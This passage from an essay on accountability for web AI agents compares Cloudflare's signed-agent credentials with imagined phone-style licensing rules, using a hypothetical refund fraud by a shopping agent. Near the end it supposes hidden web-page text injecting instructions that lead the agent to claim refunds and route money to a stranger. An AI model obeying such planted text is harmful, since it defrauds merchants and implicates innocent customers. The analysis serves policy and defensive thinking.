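A licensing system may suit a few thousand phone companies, but it could shut out a student who writes an agent over a weekend. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) quotes a test that Cloudflare proposed in April for systems that control access to the web. Under this test, anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device or browser and still get access, and Cloudflare says "we should stop" if that cannot hold.

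Critics doubt that Cloudflare's signing programme is open enough. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that signed requests are the right long-term approach, but objects that the programme lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access. In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue argues that Cloudflare has built a vendor's approval system instead of an internet protocol. These critics could accept Wendt's demand for accountability and still ask who would hold Cloudflare accountable.

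The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose would ease part of this worry. Cloudflare has used a simpler kind, Privacy Pass, since 2019, and it now handles billions of tokens a day. But anonymous credentials lack much of what Wendt wants. A website couldn't use them to single out a bad agent, and some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, would be harder to spot.

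The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Wendt wants designers to consider the phone model at least for agents that communicate by phone or message, and only "potentially more broadly". Agents that make phone calls already depend on companies that follow the phone rules. A recipe site has little use for the legal name of an operator whose agent reads one page, but a shop that ships goods and pays refunds has much more reason to want it.

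### A shopping agent that defrauds a merchant

Suppose an AI agent orders 40 pairs of headphones at $200 each for a customer. When the headphones arrive, the customer tells the agent to claim refunds for all of them, using AI-generated photos that show them broken. The shop refunds $8,000 and discovers the fraud a week later. The table compares an imagined system, modelled on American phone rules and the FCC's proposals, with the agent credentials available in late 2026.

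| | Phone-style rules for agents | Current agent credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who is identified? | The operator, and the customer through the operator's records | The web address that publishes the operator's key, and the customer if the agent presented a delegation |
| Who can revoke? | The governing board or regulator, for every shop | The shop on its own site, the operator by removing its key, or the customer by withdrawing permission |
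| How quickly? | Up to 24 hours for each company to answer a trace, then perhaps ten business days for the board to act | Immediately on the shop's own site, and up to about a day elsewhere after the operator removes its key |
| Who pays? | The shop bears the loss at first, and the operator may owe a fine | The shop bears the loss at first, and contracts and payment rules decide the rest |

Under the phone-style rules, the shop would report the orders to a tracing group. If three companies had handled them, finding the source could take up to three days. The operator would already have had to check the customer's identity, so the police would have a name to start from, though it might be false. If the operator had knowingly helped, the board could cancel its certificate, and other shops would stop accepting its agents. If the operator had been honest and careful, the sensible response would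 be to drop the customer, because expelling the operator would also punish its other customers.

With current credentials, the shop could block the operator's address within minutes. Its terms might also help. Amazon's require agents to identify themselves and to stop using its site immediately if it asks, according to Built In's *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*. But Web Bot Auth gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent, so other shops might not hear about the fraud. A dishonest operator could approach one of them the same day, or return to the first shop under a new domain. An honest operator could probably find the customer in its account records, but the Web Bot Auth draft doesn't require it to answer the shop.

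Neither system by itself returns the shop's $8,000. The FCC has proposed a base fine of $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation. The same fine for each of 40 separately signed orders would total $40,000, five times the shop's loss, but the money would go to the government. The operator would owe it only if it had claimed to know more than it did when it vouched for the orders. Such a fine would still give operators a reason to check their customers.

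With current credentials, the shop could try to recover the money from the customer, or from the operator if the shop had a contract with it that covered such losses. A signed purchase mandate wouldn't help much, because the customer did order the headphones and lied only about the damage.

The shop would have an even harder time if the customer was innocent. Suppose hidden text on a web page told the agent to claim the refunds and send the money to a stranger's account. Under either system, every signature would be valid, and the credentials would lead the shop to an operator and a customer who hadn't intended any fraud. The shop would have to trace the payments to find the thief. To recover its $8,000 without finding the thief, it would need a prior agreement about who covers losses when an agent goes wrong, like card networks' rules for stolen cards.
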